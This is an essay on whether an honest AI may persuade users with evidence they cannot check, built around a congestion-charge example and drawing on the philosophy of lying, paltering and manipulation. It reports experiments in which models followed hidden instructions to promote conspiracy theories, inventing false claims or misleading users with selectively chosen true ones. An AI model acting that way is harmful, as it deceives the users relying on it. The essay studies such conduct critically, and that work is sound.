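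The value of *q* depends heavily on how the AI picks its facts. Suppose there are 1,000 true facts about congestion charges, and 100 of them suggest that charges are harmless to shops even if they do harm. For example, sales might have risen on one street because a department store had just opened. An AI that picked facts at random would get three such misleading facts in a row about once in a thousand times. An AI that looked for them could easily fill a list of 37. For that AI, *q* and the ratio are both effectively 1, so its list should leave the user as confident as before, even though everything on it is true. A language model with web search can choose from a very large number of facts, so a long list of unchecked facts should count for little unless the user has reason to think the AI selects fairly.

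Checking a few claims can strengthen a case more than adding many unchecked ones. Once the user has verified a claim, it no longer depends on *t*, so the ceiling doesn't apply to it. Passed checks also raise *t*. Suppose a reliable AI's claims always pass a check and an unreliable AI's pass half the time. Two passed checks then raise *t* from 0.8 to 0.94, which raises the ceiling from 5 to 17. By comparison, with *q* = 0.5, going from 12 unchecked claims to 37 raises the ratio by less than 0.01.

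But such checks can't reveal unfair selection. To test for that, the user has to look at something the AI didn't choose. If version A says that takings have generally held up, the user could take a list of all the towns with a charge, pick one at random and look up what happened there. If takings fell in half of those towns, each pick would have an even chance of turning up evidence against the claim.

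## What honesty requires beyond not stating falsehoods

If an AI names only the towns where shop takings held up, everything it says will pass a check. By the usual definition it hasn't lied, but most people would call it dishonest. Honesty therefore requires more than true statements, and whether an honest AI could give the reply in version A depends on what else it requires.

### Lies, half-truths and bullshit

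Suppose the AI has found figures for ten towns with a congestion charge, and takings held steady in seven and fell in three. If it tells the user that takings held steady in all ten, it is lying, because on the traditional definition a liar says something they believe to be false, intending someone else to believe it. An AI whose search had missed the three towns would only be mistaken.

If the AI knows about all ten towns but names only the seven, it is paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. The user will probably conclude that charges don't hurt shops, and the AI is withholding the figures that would prevent that conclusion.

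A speaker can also mislead by accident. The AI might report that takings in one town rose 4% in the year after the charge came in, without considering that prices there rose 6%. The user would mistake a small loss in real terms for a gain, though nobody had tried to deceive them. Philosophers who compare lying with misleading usually mean deliberate misleading, which is roughly the same as paltering.

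Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (1986) describes a speaker who fits none of these descriptions. A liar keeps track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. Suppose the AI said that charging cuts childhood asthma by 12%, with no idea whether it does, because a health figure would complete its case. That would be bullshit even if the figure turned out to be right. In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that everything language models write is bullshit, because their designers built them to sound plausible. That seems too strong for an AI that looks things up and corrects itself. But it does fit the system in the 2025 persuasion experiments that sent whichever draft it predicted would shift opinion most, since a draft's truth played no direct part in the choice.

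Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, but many think it works by getting around people's reasoning instead of giving them something to reason about. The AI could do this by noticing that the user worries about the neighbours' opinions and saying that all the caring parents on their street already support the charge. Even if they do, that has little to do with whether the charge is a good idea. Version A could be manipulation too, if the AI made thirty claims hoping the user would give up checking. It wouldn't be manipulation if the user had asked for a thorough answer and got one.

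Lying, paltering and manipulation all depend on what the speaker believes or is trying to do, and researchers disagree about whether language models believe or try to do anything. Users also can't easily find out why a model chose its facts. It may be more practical to ask what impression a reply will predictably leave and whether the AI had information that would have corrected it.

### What a speaker implies without saying it

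Paltering works because listeners infer more than a speaker says. The British philosopher Paul Grice explained how in *Logic and Conversation*, which he gave as a lecture in 1967 and published in 1975. In one of his examples, a driver has run out of petrol, and a passer-by says there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said the garage is open, but the driver infers that the passer-by thinks it may well be, since mentioning a shut garage would be no help. Grice called this kind of implied meaning an implicature.

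The driver can draw this conclusion only by assuming that the passer-by is trying to be cooperative. Grice described cooperation in a set of maxims. A cooperative speaker gives as much information as the conversation needs and no more, says only what they believe and have adequate evidence for, stays relevant, and is clear. When a remark seems to break a maxim, the listener looks for a way to make sense of it. If a tutor's reference for a philosophy job mentions only the candidate's good English and regular attendance, the reader assumes the tutor could have said more and concludes that the candidate is no good at philosophy.

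Citing only the seven towns misleads the user in the same way. The user was worried about shops, so a cooperative speaker who knew of three towns where takings fell would have mentioned them. Because the AI mentions none, the user infers that there aren't any.

Grice also considered speakers who give too much information. He wasn't sure this broke a maxim, since it might only waste time, but he noted that it can mislead listeners, who assume the extra detail must have a point. In another of his examples, someone asks whether a thing is true, and the speaker says that it is, adds that it is certain, and gives the evidence. Grice thought that if the speaker seems to be doing this on purpose, it suggests the matter is controversial. By that reasoning, thirty claims for a congestion charge ought to make the user suspect there is another side. Listeners in the persuasion experiments showed little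 sign of reacting this way, perhaps because they expect AI systems to be long-winded.

### What a dozen citations imply

A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves, as the passer-by could by adding "but it may be shut." We can roughly test what version A's citations imply by asking whether the user would feel that the AI had taken something back if it added a disclaimer.

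"I haven't opened any of these pages" would certainly have that effect. A list of sources implies that the speaker has read them, or at least the relevant parts. This is often doubtful with real AI systems. Some citations may rest on a search engine's snippet, and Seo and colleagues found that about three in ten cited sentences didn't faithfully reflect the page. In version A the pages do support the text, so the implication isn't a problem.

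Whether a list of studies implies that it is representative depends on who seems to be presenting it. Nobody would be surprised if a barrister or a campaign group admitted to looking only for studies that support the charge. The same admission from a general-purpose assistant would be surprising, because a user who raises a doubt with it expects it to have looked at both sides. A campaign that puts its own instructions into an assistant that looks neutral therefore benefits from an implication it knows to be false.

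Suppose an AI cites a dozen sources and tells the user, "You won't be able to read two of these, and checking the rest would take you all evening." The user might be annoyed but would hardly feel deceived, since they could see how long the list was. Readers of encyclopedias and journal articles don't take footnotes as a promise that they personally could confirm everything. The AI's citations likewise seem to imply something weaker than that the user can check them. This makes it hard to derive a rule against winning arguments on uncheckable evidence from the ordinary duty not to mislead, because citing such evidence would mislead the user only if the citations implied that the user could check it.

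Footnotes seem to imply that somebody could check the claims, so the writer would risk embarrassment by getting them wrong. This is usually true in print, but hardly anyone except the user will ever see a private chat, so an error in it would embarrass no one. A user who trusts version A because it looks like a well-referenced article may therefore be relying on a safeguard that isn't there. The AI could fix this without shortening its reply by telling the user that nobody has reviewed the answer, though users soon stop noticing a disclaimer that appears under every reply.

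That leaves the implication that the case is as strong as it looks. Most users would think again if they learned that there is about as much evidence on the other side, or that nine of the AI's twelve sources use the same survey. An AI that knows either fact and leaves it out has misled the user, even if all its claims are accurate. The rival to the restraint rule should therefore define fair selection to cover how independent the sources are, as well as which ones the AI picks.

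Explicitly denying an implication may not undo its effect. In the study by Ding and colleagues, citations raised trust in an answer even when the links came from other people's questions. People may respond to the sight of references without inferring anything in particular from them, in which case a disclaimer might not help much.

### Whether misleading is as bad as lying

Many people think lying is worse than paltering. If paltering were a minor fault by comparison, an AI that made only accurate claims would be honest enough for most purposes. Kant told his students that someone may pack their bags to make others think they are leaving on a journey, because the others have no right to demand a statement of their plans. The onlookers draw their own conclusion without being told anything.

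Jonathan Adler defended a version of this view in *Lying, Deceiving, or Falsely Implicating* (1997). On this view, a listener who believes a lie has relied on the speaker's word, while a listener who draws a false inference from a true statement has contributed to the mistake. Stuart Green, a professor of criminal law, linked the idea to a principle of "listener beware" in *Lying, Misleading, and Falsely Denying* (2001).

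American perjury law follows a similar principle. In a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston answered that his company had had one for about six months. That was true, but he had also had a personal account. In 1973 the Supreme Court threw out his perjury conviction, reasoning that the lawyer should have noticed he hadn't answered the question and asked it again.

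In *Liar!* (2013), Jonathan Webber argues that lying does more harm than misleading to a society that needs reliable information. Someone caught lying loses credibility both for what they say and for what they imply, while someone caught misleading loses it only for what they imply, so people can still rely on their literal words.

Bernard Williams rejected the moral distinction between lying and misleading in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), where he accused its defenders of making a fetish of assertion. In *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* (2012), Jennifer Saul imagines a dying woman who asks whether her son is well. The speaker saw him yesterday, happy and healthy, but knows that he has since been killed. Saul finds it hard to believe that answering "I saw him yesterday and he was happy and healthy" is morally any better than answering "he's fine". She thinks misleading is generally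 no better than lying, though a person's preference for one over the other may reveal something about their character. Clea Rees argues in *Better Lie!* (2014) that deliberate misleading is usually worse than lying, because it exploits more of the listener's trust. The listener has to assume that the speaker is being cooperative and then infer the false conclusion.

People seem to judge paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, differently when they do it than when it is done to them. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) found that negotiators who paltered tended to stress that they had told the truth, while their counterparts stressed that they had been misled. The counterparts were especially critical of paltering in answer to a direct question, and users often ask an AI direct questions.

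The arguments for judging misleading less harshly than lying are weaker for an AI that talks like version A. Bronston's questioner was a trained lawyer who had only one evasive answer to notice. A user who reads thirty claims could draw a false inference from any of them, and doesn't know enough about shop takings to see what to ask next. Webber's argument is also weaker here, because the user relies on the implied claim that the list is a fair sample at least as much as on any single figure in it. An AI whose individual statements are reliable, but which can't be trusted to choose its facts fairly, is of little use to someone deciding what to think about a road charge.

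So there is a good case for counting fair selection as part of honesty, as the rival to the restraint rule does. But this dispute is about speakers who leave a false impression. If version A's selection is fair and the user ends up about as confident as the evidence warrants, nobody has misled them. Saul and Rees give no reason to object to version A in that case.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories with true claims

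Experiments on conspiracy theories give some idea of how far an AI can mislead people while saying mostly true things. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 took part. They then chatted for several minutes with an AI whose hidden instructions were to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. A fact-checking model judged 91% of the theories false.

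Three of the four experiments used GPT-4o. The first used a version with nearly all its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. Both were allowed to invent evidence. In the third, the standard version was instructed to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments.

| GPT-4o version | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
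|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Accurate claims only | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, it was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them, and OpenAI's standard safeguards made no detectable difference. People in the first experiment rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against, and thought the AI promoting them was about as unbiased as the one debunking them. Restricting the model to accurate claims reduced its effectiveness at promoting the theories by more than half and had no detectable effect on its debunking.

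Part of this reduction came from conversations in which the model failed to promote the theory. This happened in about 15% of the conversations in which it was told to, often because it began by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was roughly 8 points, or 64% of the standard model's. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the failures, but by these figures weaker arguments account for about half of it.

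The remaining 8 points are the worrying part. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model was paltering, by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context, and placing true claims side by side so that they implied something false. For example, a model arguing that aircraft trails contain mind-altering chemicals could truthfully say that the US Navy sprayed bacteria over San Francisco in 1950 and that companies seed clouds to make rain.

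Some of the increase in belief may have come from false claims, however. At about 12 checkable claims per conversation, a false rate of 5.9% still means roughly two false claims for every three conversations, and one striking falsehood could have a large effect. The researchers therefore looked at the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, where belief in the theory still rose by about 11 points in the first two experiments and by 5 in the third. This evidence is also only suggestive, because it may be easier to make accurate claims about theories that have some truth in them. The researchers call the third experiment's results exploratory because they hadn't registered it in advance as a separate study and had recruited its participants separately.

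They distinguish an argument's local truth, meaning whether each claim in it is true, from its global truth, meaning whether its conclusion is true. The experiments suggest that local truth is a poor guide to global truth. An honest speaker can be held to a standard somewhere between the two, which is to give a fair picture of the available evidence. Global truth isn't quite the right standard because an AI can lead the user to a true conclusion dishonestly, as it would if it hid the three bad towns and congestion charges turned out to be harmless to shops. An AI that reported all the evidence fairly might also lead the user to a false conclusion, because the evidence itself was misleading.

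Paltering is also harder to undo than lying. In the first experiment, after people had heard the case for a conspiracy theory, a second AI went through the false claims with them, and their belief dropped to about 6 points below where it had started. A fact-checker has little to correct when the claims are true but misleading, and Costello and colleagues worry that automated systems for detecting AI deception might have the same trouble.

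In the fourth experiment, four leading models of the time were told to argue for or against a theory and were again allowed to invent evidence. The only safeguards were those set by the models' developers.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory when told to | False claims when told to | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
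| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and sometimes refused outright. The other three models complied. Claude's share of false claims was about half that of Grok and Gemini, and it was at least as persuasive, which again suggests that the falsehoods weren't what persuaded people. GPT-5.2's results show that a developer can build a capable model that resists an instruction to mislead, but resisting was easier here than it would be with the congestion charge. Most of the conspiracy theories were plainly false, so a model could recognise a bad request just from the conclusion it was told to argue for. The congestion charge might be good or bad for the town, so a model would have to judge whether its own selection of facts was fair.

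### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Two of them bear on version A. Under honesty and transparency, the model should tell the truth about its knowledge, actions and doubts, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Under human agency, it should help people get better at understanding things and at making and acting on their own decisions.

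OpenAI has treated selecting facts to mislead as a form of lying. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes a rule from a 2025 version against lying "by making untrue statements or by omitting important context". Another 2025 rule barred the model from steering users towards an agenda of its own, including by emphasising facts selectively or concealing relevant ones. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the versions line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the new one similar to the old in philosophy and in practice.

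Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should approach questions objectively by default but can take a side when asked. The request can come from the user or from a developer building a product on the model. A campaign group could therefore ask for one-sided arguments, within limits. OpenAI (2025) lists commitments that hold for every use of its models, including not to allow their use for targeted or large-scale manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 update left these commitments unchanged.

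The passages on users' own reasoning that Mowshowitz quotes mostly concern what a person wants, such as whether they would regret sending an angry email. The model may point out considerations that would help the person reflect, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made. The same rule applied to beliefs would prohibit steering the user towards the charge because they would surely support it if they read all the studies. OpenAI's short descriptions of its values don't mention evidence a user can't check. An AI that took those values seriously might still prefer version B, since a table the user can read helps them understand more than a dozen links they will never open.

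In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic holds its Claude models to a stricter standard of honesty than many people hold each other to, ruling out even white lies. One of its reasons, which Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, is that people will need to be able to trust what AIs tell them as AIs become more capable and influential.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should never try to create a false impression, including through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implicature. Telling the user about only seven of the ten towns would therefore clearly violate this rule. Persuasive writing at the user's request is allowed because neither the user nor Claude takes it as Claude's sincere assertion.

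Anthropic also bars Claude from changing people's minds by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases. Claude may share evidence, give sound arguments, and appeal to emotion in ways that are accurate and relevant. Whether version A breaks this rule depends on why long lists persuade people, which the experiments have left open. If each claim gives the user another reason, a long list is legitimate. But if people take the length of a list as a sign of a strong case, an AI that lengthened its list for that reason would be exploiting a bias, even if every claim is true.

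A written rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour, as the results for Claude Opus 4.6 show. The people in that experiment hadn't asked for a persuasive exercise. Claude nearly always followed a hidden instruction to mislead them, although Anthropic's rules forbid businesses that deploy Claude from turning it against its users in this way. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

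Of the two companies, Anthropic comes closer to addressing evidence that the user can't check. It wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives, to be wary of promoting its own views, and to respect people's right to reach conclusions by their own reasoning. But it doesn't ask Claude to withhold claims that users can't check. People rely on good doctors and encyclopedias for much that they can't verify, and Anthropic thinks they can rely on an AI in the same way, as long as the AI is reliable and their trust is sensitive to how reliable it is.

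A developer can work on the first condition by making the AI accurate and fair. The second is harder to meet with replies like version A, because a user who would have been just as impressed by thirty claims from a careless AI does not trust this one for its reliability, even if it is reliable.

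## The argument for holding back, premise by premise

An AI can give a user accurate, fairly chosen evidence that they can't check without breaking any ordinary rule against misleading people. Anyone who defends the restraint rule as a matter of honesty therefore needs a further argument. The best one concerns how sure the user ends up:

1. Someone who offers evidence invites the listener to judge the conclusion by it.
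2. A listener who can't check the evidence is relying on the speaker's word.
3. A mass of such evidence makes the listener surer than the speaker's word warrants.
4. A speaker who knowingly makes someone surer than is warranted, by seeming to have shown what they have only asserted, misleads that person.
5. So an honest AI does not persuade people this way.

A listener's warranted confidence is how sure they should be, given what they have checked and how much reason they have to trust the speaker. The user in version A checked nothing, so their warranted confidence depends almost entirely on their reasons for trusting the AI. The objection is that version A looks like a demonstration when the user has only the AI's word, given thirty times. This objection applies even if the AI said nothing false and left nothing out.

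### Offering evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the person in Kant's example who packs a suitcase gives onlookers evidence of a journey without inviting them to notice it. By contrast, an AI that answers a user's doubt with thirty facts openly presents them as reasons. This fits Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas's definition of rational persuasion, quoted in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* (McKenna 2025). The persuader changes the listener's attitude only by giving reasons, the listener changes it because they recognise some of those reasons, and the persuader intends all of this.

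But some lists are only for reference. A leaflet's writer isn't asking anyone to judge it by the further reading at the end. An AI could give one main reason for the congestion charge and attach the other facts for users who want to look further. The first premise would be false of that list. The list might still persuade people, though, since Ding and colleagues found that even random citations raised trust. An AI that knew this couldn't escape blame just by labelling its list "for reference". In version A, however, the thirty claims are the answer itself rather than a reference list.

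### Relying on the speaker's word

*Understanding that We're Getting Told*, an essay in a student journal, quotes Moran's contrast between a photograph and a sketch. A photograph is evidence of what happened no matter who hands it over, while a sketch depends on the word of the person who drew it. Version B's table is close to a photograph, and Version A is more like thirty sketches by the same person.

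A user who can't check a claim can still judge whether it is plausible and consistent with the other claims. Someone who knows the high street would doubt that half its shops had closed. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students without feedback who at first disagreed with the assistant were about 1.7 times as likely to come to agree with it when it was right as when it was wrong. At that ratio, a student who started with even odds that the assistant was right, and then found it convincing, should have been only about 63% sure it was right. The students were using some judgement of their own, but it added little to the assistant's word.

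On an unfamiliar subject it may add nothing. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019, first posted in 2013), Scott Alexander recalls reading *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's work of pseudohistory. The book convinced him completely, then the rebuttals did, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth by reading other cranks, some almost as persuasive, whose theories couldn't all be true. If the story of Noah's Flood came from the sinking of Atlantis, for example, it didn't come from a shift in the Earth's orbit. Alexander decided that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history, and he now accepts what the professors say.

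The chance that someone else will check might also keep a speaker accurate. Suppose a million people a day get an answer with links and 1% of them open one. Those ten thousand daily checks are enough to expose a mistake the model makes often. Even if the model has no reputation to lose, its developer does, and can retrain it. But a wrong figure about one town's shops will probably go unnoticed, because the only person in a position to catch it is a user who doesn't check. So other people's checks give the user some reason to trust the AI in general, but little reason to trust a particular figure.

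The second premise is therefore roughly right, although reliance comes in degrees. It is less clear that reliance is a fault. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) holds that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's rational scrutiny. This could mean that the evidence would hold up if the user examined it, in which case version A may well pass. If the user must actually have examined the evidence, version A fails, but so do most arguments that rely on footnotes, because readers rarely check them.

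Loi wants AI systems to judge a source's credibility separately from the strength of its argument. Users could do the same with an AI's argument by imagining that its thirty claims came from an anonymous leaflet. If the argument then looks much weaker, most of its strength came from trust in the AI.

### Whether a long list makes people too sure

*The Seductions of Clarity* (Nguyen, 2021) describes one way it could happen. Nobody can investigate everything fully, so people treat a feeling of clarity as a sign that they can stop. That feeling usually accompanies real understanding, but not always. It arises when scattered facts fit together and when explanations come easily, and someone who doesn't care about accuracy is free to design a case that has both effects. Nguyen's first example is the conspiracy theory, which explains every event and every critic with the same story. He quotes a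 flat-Earth believer who says the universe is "now more manageable."

Version A could produce the same feeling with true claims. It answers each of the user's worries, so the user stops just when they might have started opening links. But Nguyen presents the idea as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing, and trusting a feeling of clarity isn't always a mistake. He cites work by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach suggesting that ease of understanding is a good guide to truth when people hear more true statements than false ones. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) similarly argues that using a reliable mental shortcut is rational, and that prompting someone to use one need not be manipulative.

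Whether a user is too sure therefore depends on the case. Under the earlier model of unchecked claims, a user who starts out undecided and thinks the AI is 80% likely to be reliable can become up to about 83% sure. That user may be too cautious if version A leaves them 70% sure, and is too sure if it leaves them certain.

The persuasion experiments don't settle which is more common. In 2026 the AI moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. If we treat agreement as a probability, which is a stretch, an undecided listener would have ended up about 63% sure. That is a modest shift if the adviser is probably reliable and selects its facts fairly. But these AIs had instructions to persuade. If they picked only favourable facts from a huge supply, their lists should hardly have moved anyone, and even 13 points was too much.

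Excess confidence can also bring people closer to the truth when the AI is more reliable than they have reason to think. Suppose a user's warranted confidence is 83% but version A leaves them 95% sure. We can score a belief by counting true as 1 and false as 0, then squaring the difference between that value and the person's confidence, so lower scores are better. If the AI's conclusions are right 95% of the time, the overconfident user scores 0.05 on average, and a user who stops at 83% scores 0.06. If the AI is right only 70% of the time, the overconfident user does worse, scoring 0.27 against 0.23.

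That doesn't make it an acceptable way to persuade people. McKenna argues that a method may be wrong to use even if it leads people to change their minds rationally, and the same seems true of a method that leads them to the truth. The overconfident user would have been just as sure after talking to the AI that is right 70% of the time.

Alexander's essay suggests that the listener, rather than the speaker, should hold back. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, he says, finding an argument convincing is no evidence for its conclusion, and the listener should keep the opinion they had. A user who did this would never become too sure, however long the AI's list of evidence. Alexander thinks most people already refuse to let anyone argue them into beliefs that sound weird, and are right to.

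But he is glad that some people don't do this, because only they can find out when something basic is wrong. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the same worry about AI, that people may respond to powerful persuasion with stubbornness and ignore important new considerations. If AI systems often win arguments with evidence nobody can check, users may learn to ignore their good arguments too. This is a reason for restraint even if no individual reply misleads anyone, but it is more about keeping people willing to listen than about honesty.

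### Misleading without meaning to

A speaker might give a long list without intending the listener to think it settles the matter. A librarian who fetches twelve books for a reader hasn't misled the reader, even if the reader is too impressed by the size of the pile. The librarian isn't at fault under the fourth premise because it includes the word "knowingly", but a speaker who can foresee the mistake and easily prevent it is still partly to blame.

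It is hard to tell what an AI knows or intends. *Truthful AI* (2021) says it is very difficult to evaluate the honesty of an arbitrary AI system. It adds that training could give a system an incentive to get around honesty constraints even if its developer did not intend to deceive anyone. A rule that applied only when an AI meant to overstate its case would therefore be almost impossible to enforce.

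Nguyen offers a way to think about this without relying on intentions. An excellent pastry shop is a hostile environment for someone trying to eat healthily, though the baker means no harm. Nguyen also borrows the philosopher A. W. Eaton's idea that if a feature of an artefact keeps getting copied because of its effect, producing that effect is part of the artefact's function, whatever the designer intended. On this view, if a model gives long lists because raters found them convincing, convincing people is part of what the lists are for. The 2025 experiments suggest this can happen, since open models made slightly more claims when a reward model picked the drafts most likely to shift opinion.

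A developer that knows this about its model can't call the effect an accident. The average effect of lists doesn't show how a particular list affected a particular user, but an AI can find out by asking how sure the user is now and which point persuaded them. If the user says they're certain and that the number of studies convinced them, their answers show there is a problem.

The AI can then correct the impression without withdrawing any evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that experts often define manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, though where this differs from rational persuasion is contentious in practice. The AI in version A could make the user more aware by saying, "Most of this rests on my word, and the shop figures all come from one report." If the user stays certain after reading that,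 the mistake is their own. But the warning has to be specific, because people soon stop reading a standard one.

### Doctors and textbooks

A cardiologist may persuade a patient to take a drug by citing trials that the patient can't evaluate, and school textbooks are full of results that pupils can't test. If honest AI systems mustn't persuade people this way, it is hard to see why honest doctors and textbook writers may.

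This objection weakens the restraint rule more than it weakens the five-step argument. The rule prohibits changing someone's mind with evidence they can't check, which is what the cardiologist does. But the argument applies only if the patient ends up too sure. On the earlier model, a patient who has good reason to be 99% sure that the doctor is reliable may be up to 99% sure of what the doctor says.

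Doctors are also slow to be persuaded. Alexander once heard someone complain both that doctors ignore exciting new studies and that 50% to 90% of medical studies are wrong. In his account, the profession trusts nothing until repeated studies and meta-analyses have tested it, and it has organisations that sift these and say what to conclude. A good doctor's advice therefore rests on many checks delegated to others. Most doctors also say what they recommend without reciting thirty trials, and the patient knows that this is advice.

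An AI could earn the same standing in a subject if it had a comparable record there and users had good reason to know about it. The third premise would then be false of that AI in that subject. So even if the argument counts against version A today, it might not in a few years.

### What happens to the evidence held back

Suppose the AI knows of ten studies of shop takings, all too technical for the user to check. Seven found no loss and three found a loss. Under a strict restraint rule, the AI can't use the seven to argue for the charge. If it mentions only the other three, the user hears a one-sided case against the charge. If it mentions none, the user may decide based on version B's traffic table, without learning that three studies found the harm the user was worried about. The AI can't summarise the studies either, because "seven of ten found no loss" is another claim that the user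 can't check.

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, explains why leaving out true evidence can wrong someone even if the conclusion is correct. In his example, Anna defends a strongly pro-choice position to Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would take as a reason for caution, but she thinks he would be mistaken to do so and doesn't mention them. Breakey calls this rational manipulation. It requires that the persuader sincerely believes the conclusion, deliberately suppresses a true fact for fear that it would mislead the listener, and has given the listener no compelling reason to expect the omission. Breakey thinks this wrongs Bob because Bob would want to decide on all the evidence he considered relevant.

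An AI that left out the three studies because the user couldn't check them would have a different motive from Anna's, so it might not fit Breakey's definition, but the user would be just as badly informed. Breakey lets people lead with their best points when time is short, but he says this excuse no longer applies in a long discussion. He also objects that rational manipulation works only if the listener doesn't know about it. An AI could avoid this by telling the user that it has left out ten technical studies, three of which found losses, and offering to go through them.

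Withholding evidence can also be paternalistic. Bondy (2024) describes epistemic paternalism as, roughly, interfering in people's inquiry for their own epistemic benefit. An AI does this when it hides a study because it thinks the user can't judge it. It may also be underestimating the user, who might have an economist friend to ask.

However, version A may be paternalistic too. Tsai's *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) argues that offering someone reasons can be paternalistic if it comes from distrust of their judgement, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on something that is theirs to decide. A user who mentioned a doubt in passing and got thirty facts in reply might feel treated this way. A response to Tsai, *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017), agrees that offering reasons can be objectionable but argues that this is because it goes against the person's will.

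If that is right, the AI can often settle this by asking how much evidence the user wants. A user who asks for everything should get everything, including what they can't check. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) contains a set of values for language models that favours encouraging independent verification and counts epistemic paternalism as a violation. An AI can respect both by helping users check what they can without hiding the rest.

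### Simple arguments and correct ones

Suppose shop takings in another town rose 4% in the year after a charge came in, but a careful study of similar towns estimates that they would have risen 7% without it. The user can quickly confirm the 4% but can't assess the study. Under the restraint rule, an AI arguing for the charge could cite the 4%, but an AI arguing against it couldn't use the study. The rule would favour the claim that is easy to check over the one that gives a truer picture. Similarly, in an argument about climate change, an AI could cite snow in May but couldn't rest its case on climate models that few people can evaluate.

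Nguyen's essay helps the case against both version A and version B. His second example of misleading clarity is the use of simple numbers for complicated things. A university where he once worked required test scores as evidence of teaching quality. Its database automatically counted the scores towards the aims of the course, then those of the department, and finally the university's core values. Everyone could see how the numbers connected, so it was easy to stop asking whether they measured a good education. Nguyen, drawing on the historian Theodore Porter, says that numbers are easy to share widely because people have stripped out the context.

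Version B's main claim has this problem. Four in ten cars drive through the centre in the morning peak without stopping, and the AI says they therefore bring the shops no business. But some of those drivers may stop on the way home. The survey covers only the mornings, so a user who checks the table will find the right number and may never think of the evening. Nguyen advises people to become more suspicious of ideas that are effortless and seem to explain everything. Høeg's *In Defence of Obfuscation* similarly warns that prizing clarity in ethics risks misrepresenting complicated thinking.

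A defender of restraint can reply that checkable arguments don't have to be simple. A person can check the product of two large matrices with a few quick tests, and a computer can check a proof that no one could read. An AI might make a difficult study easier to check by showing the user the two or three comparisons that matter most. Where that isn't possible, an honest AI should surely give the better argument and say that it rests on trust.

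### What survives

Even if all four premises are true of some reply, they don't support a rule as broad as the restraint rule. They show only that it is wrong to make someone too sure by passing off an assertion as a demonstration, and an AI can avoid doing that while still using evidence the user can't check. The premises support a narrower rule, that an honest AI does not knowingly leave a user surer than they have reason to be by letting them mistake its word for proof.

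This is much narrower than the restraint rule. It allows forecasts and technical studies, and an AI may persuade people as a good doctor does once they have good reason to trust it as much as they would the doctor. It doesn't limit the number of claims, and it doesn't apply to a user who reads all thirty claims and ends up cautiously in favour.

It is also broader in one way. The restraint rule is about evidence that users can't check, but how confident users should be depends on what they have checked. A user who never opens version B's table is relying on the AI's word, and may be too sure of the conclusion even though they could have checked the evidence with one click. The AI then has the same duty to correct them as in version A.

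Marchal and colleagues come closest to proposing such a duty for AI systems. They want an AI's claims to be structured so that someone could prove them wrong. On request, the AI should explain how it reached a conclusion, how it weighed conflicting evidence, and what would overturn the conclusion. They don't ask it to withhold claims the user can't verify. For the congestion charge, the AI might say that it would change its view if takings had fallen in most towns without a railway station. The user probably couldn't check that either, but they would know what the argument depends on and that they had only the AI's word for it.

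## Four possible rules, compared on hard cases

A developer who wants an honest AI has to decide what it should do with evidence the user can't check. The AI could hold that evidence back, but there are at least three other options.

### The rules, and the answers they give

In the congestion charge case, the AI has the traffic survey, which the user can check, and the ten technical studies of shop takings, which the user can't. Seven of the ten studies are reassuring.

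Under the restraint rule, the AI argues only from claims this user could check. It may mention that other evidence exists, but may not use it to change the user's mind. It might answer: "About four in ten cars entering the centre in the morning peak drive through without stopping, as you can see in this table. Researchers have also studied shop takings in ten towns, but I'm not relying on that because you couldn't judge it."

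The disclosure rule lets the AI use any accurate evidence, as long as it says which parts the user has to take on trust and how sure it is. It could add: "Seven of the ten studies found no loss of trade and three found a loss. You have only my word for that summary. I think it's about 70% likely that your shops would be fine."

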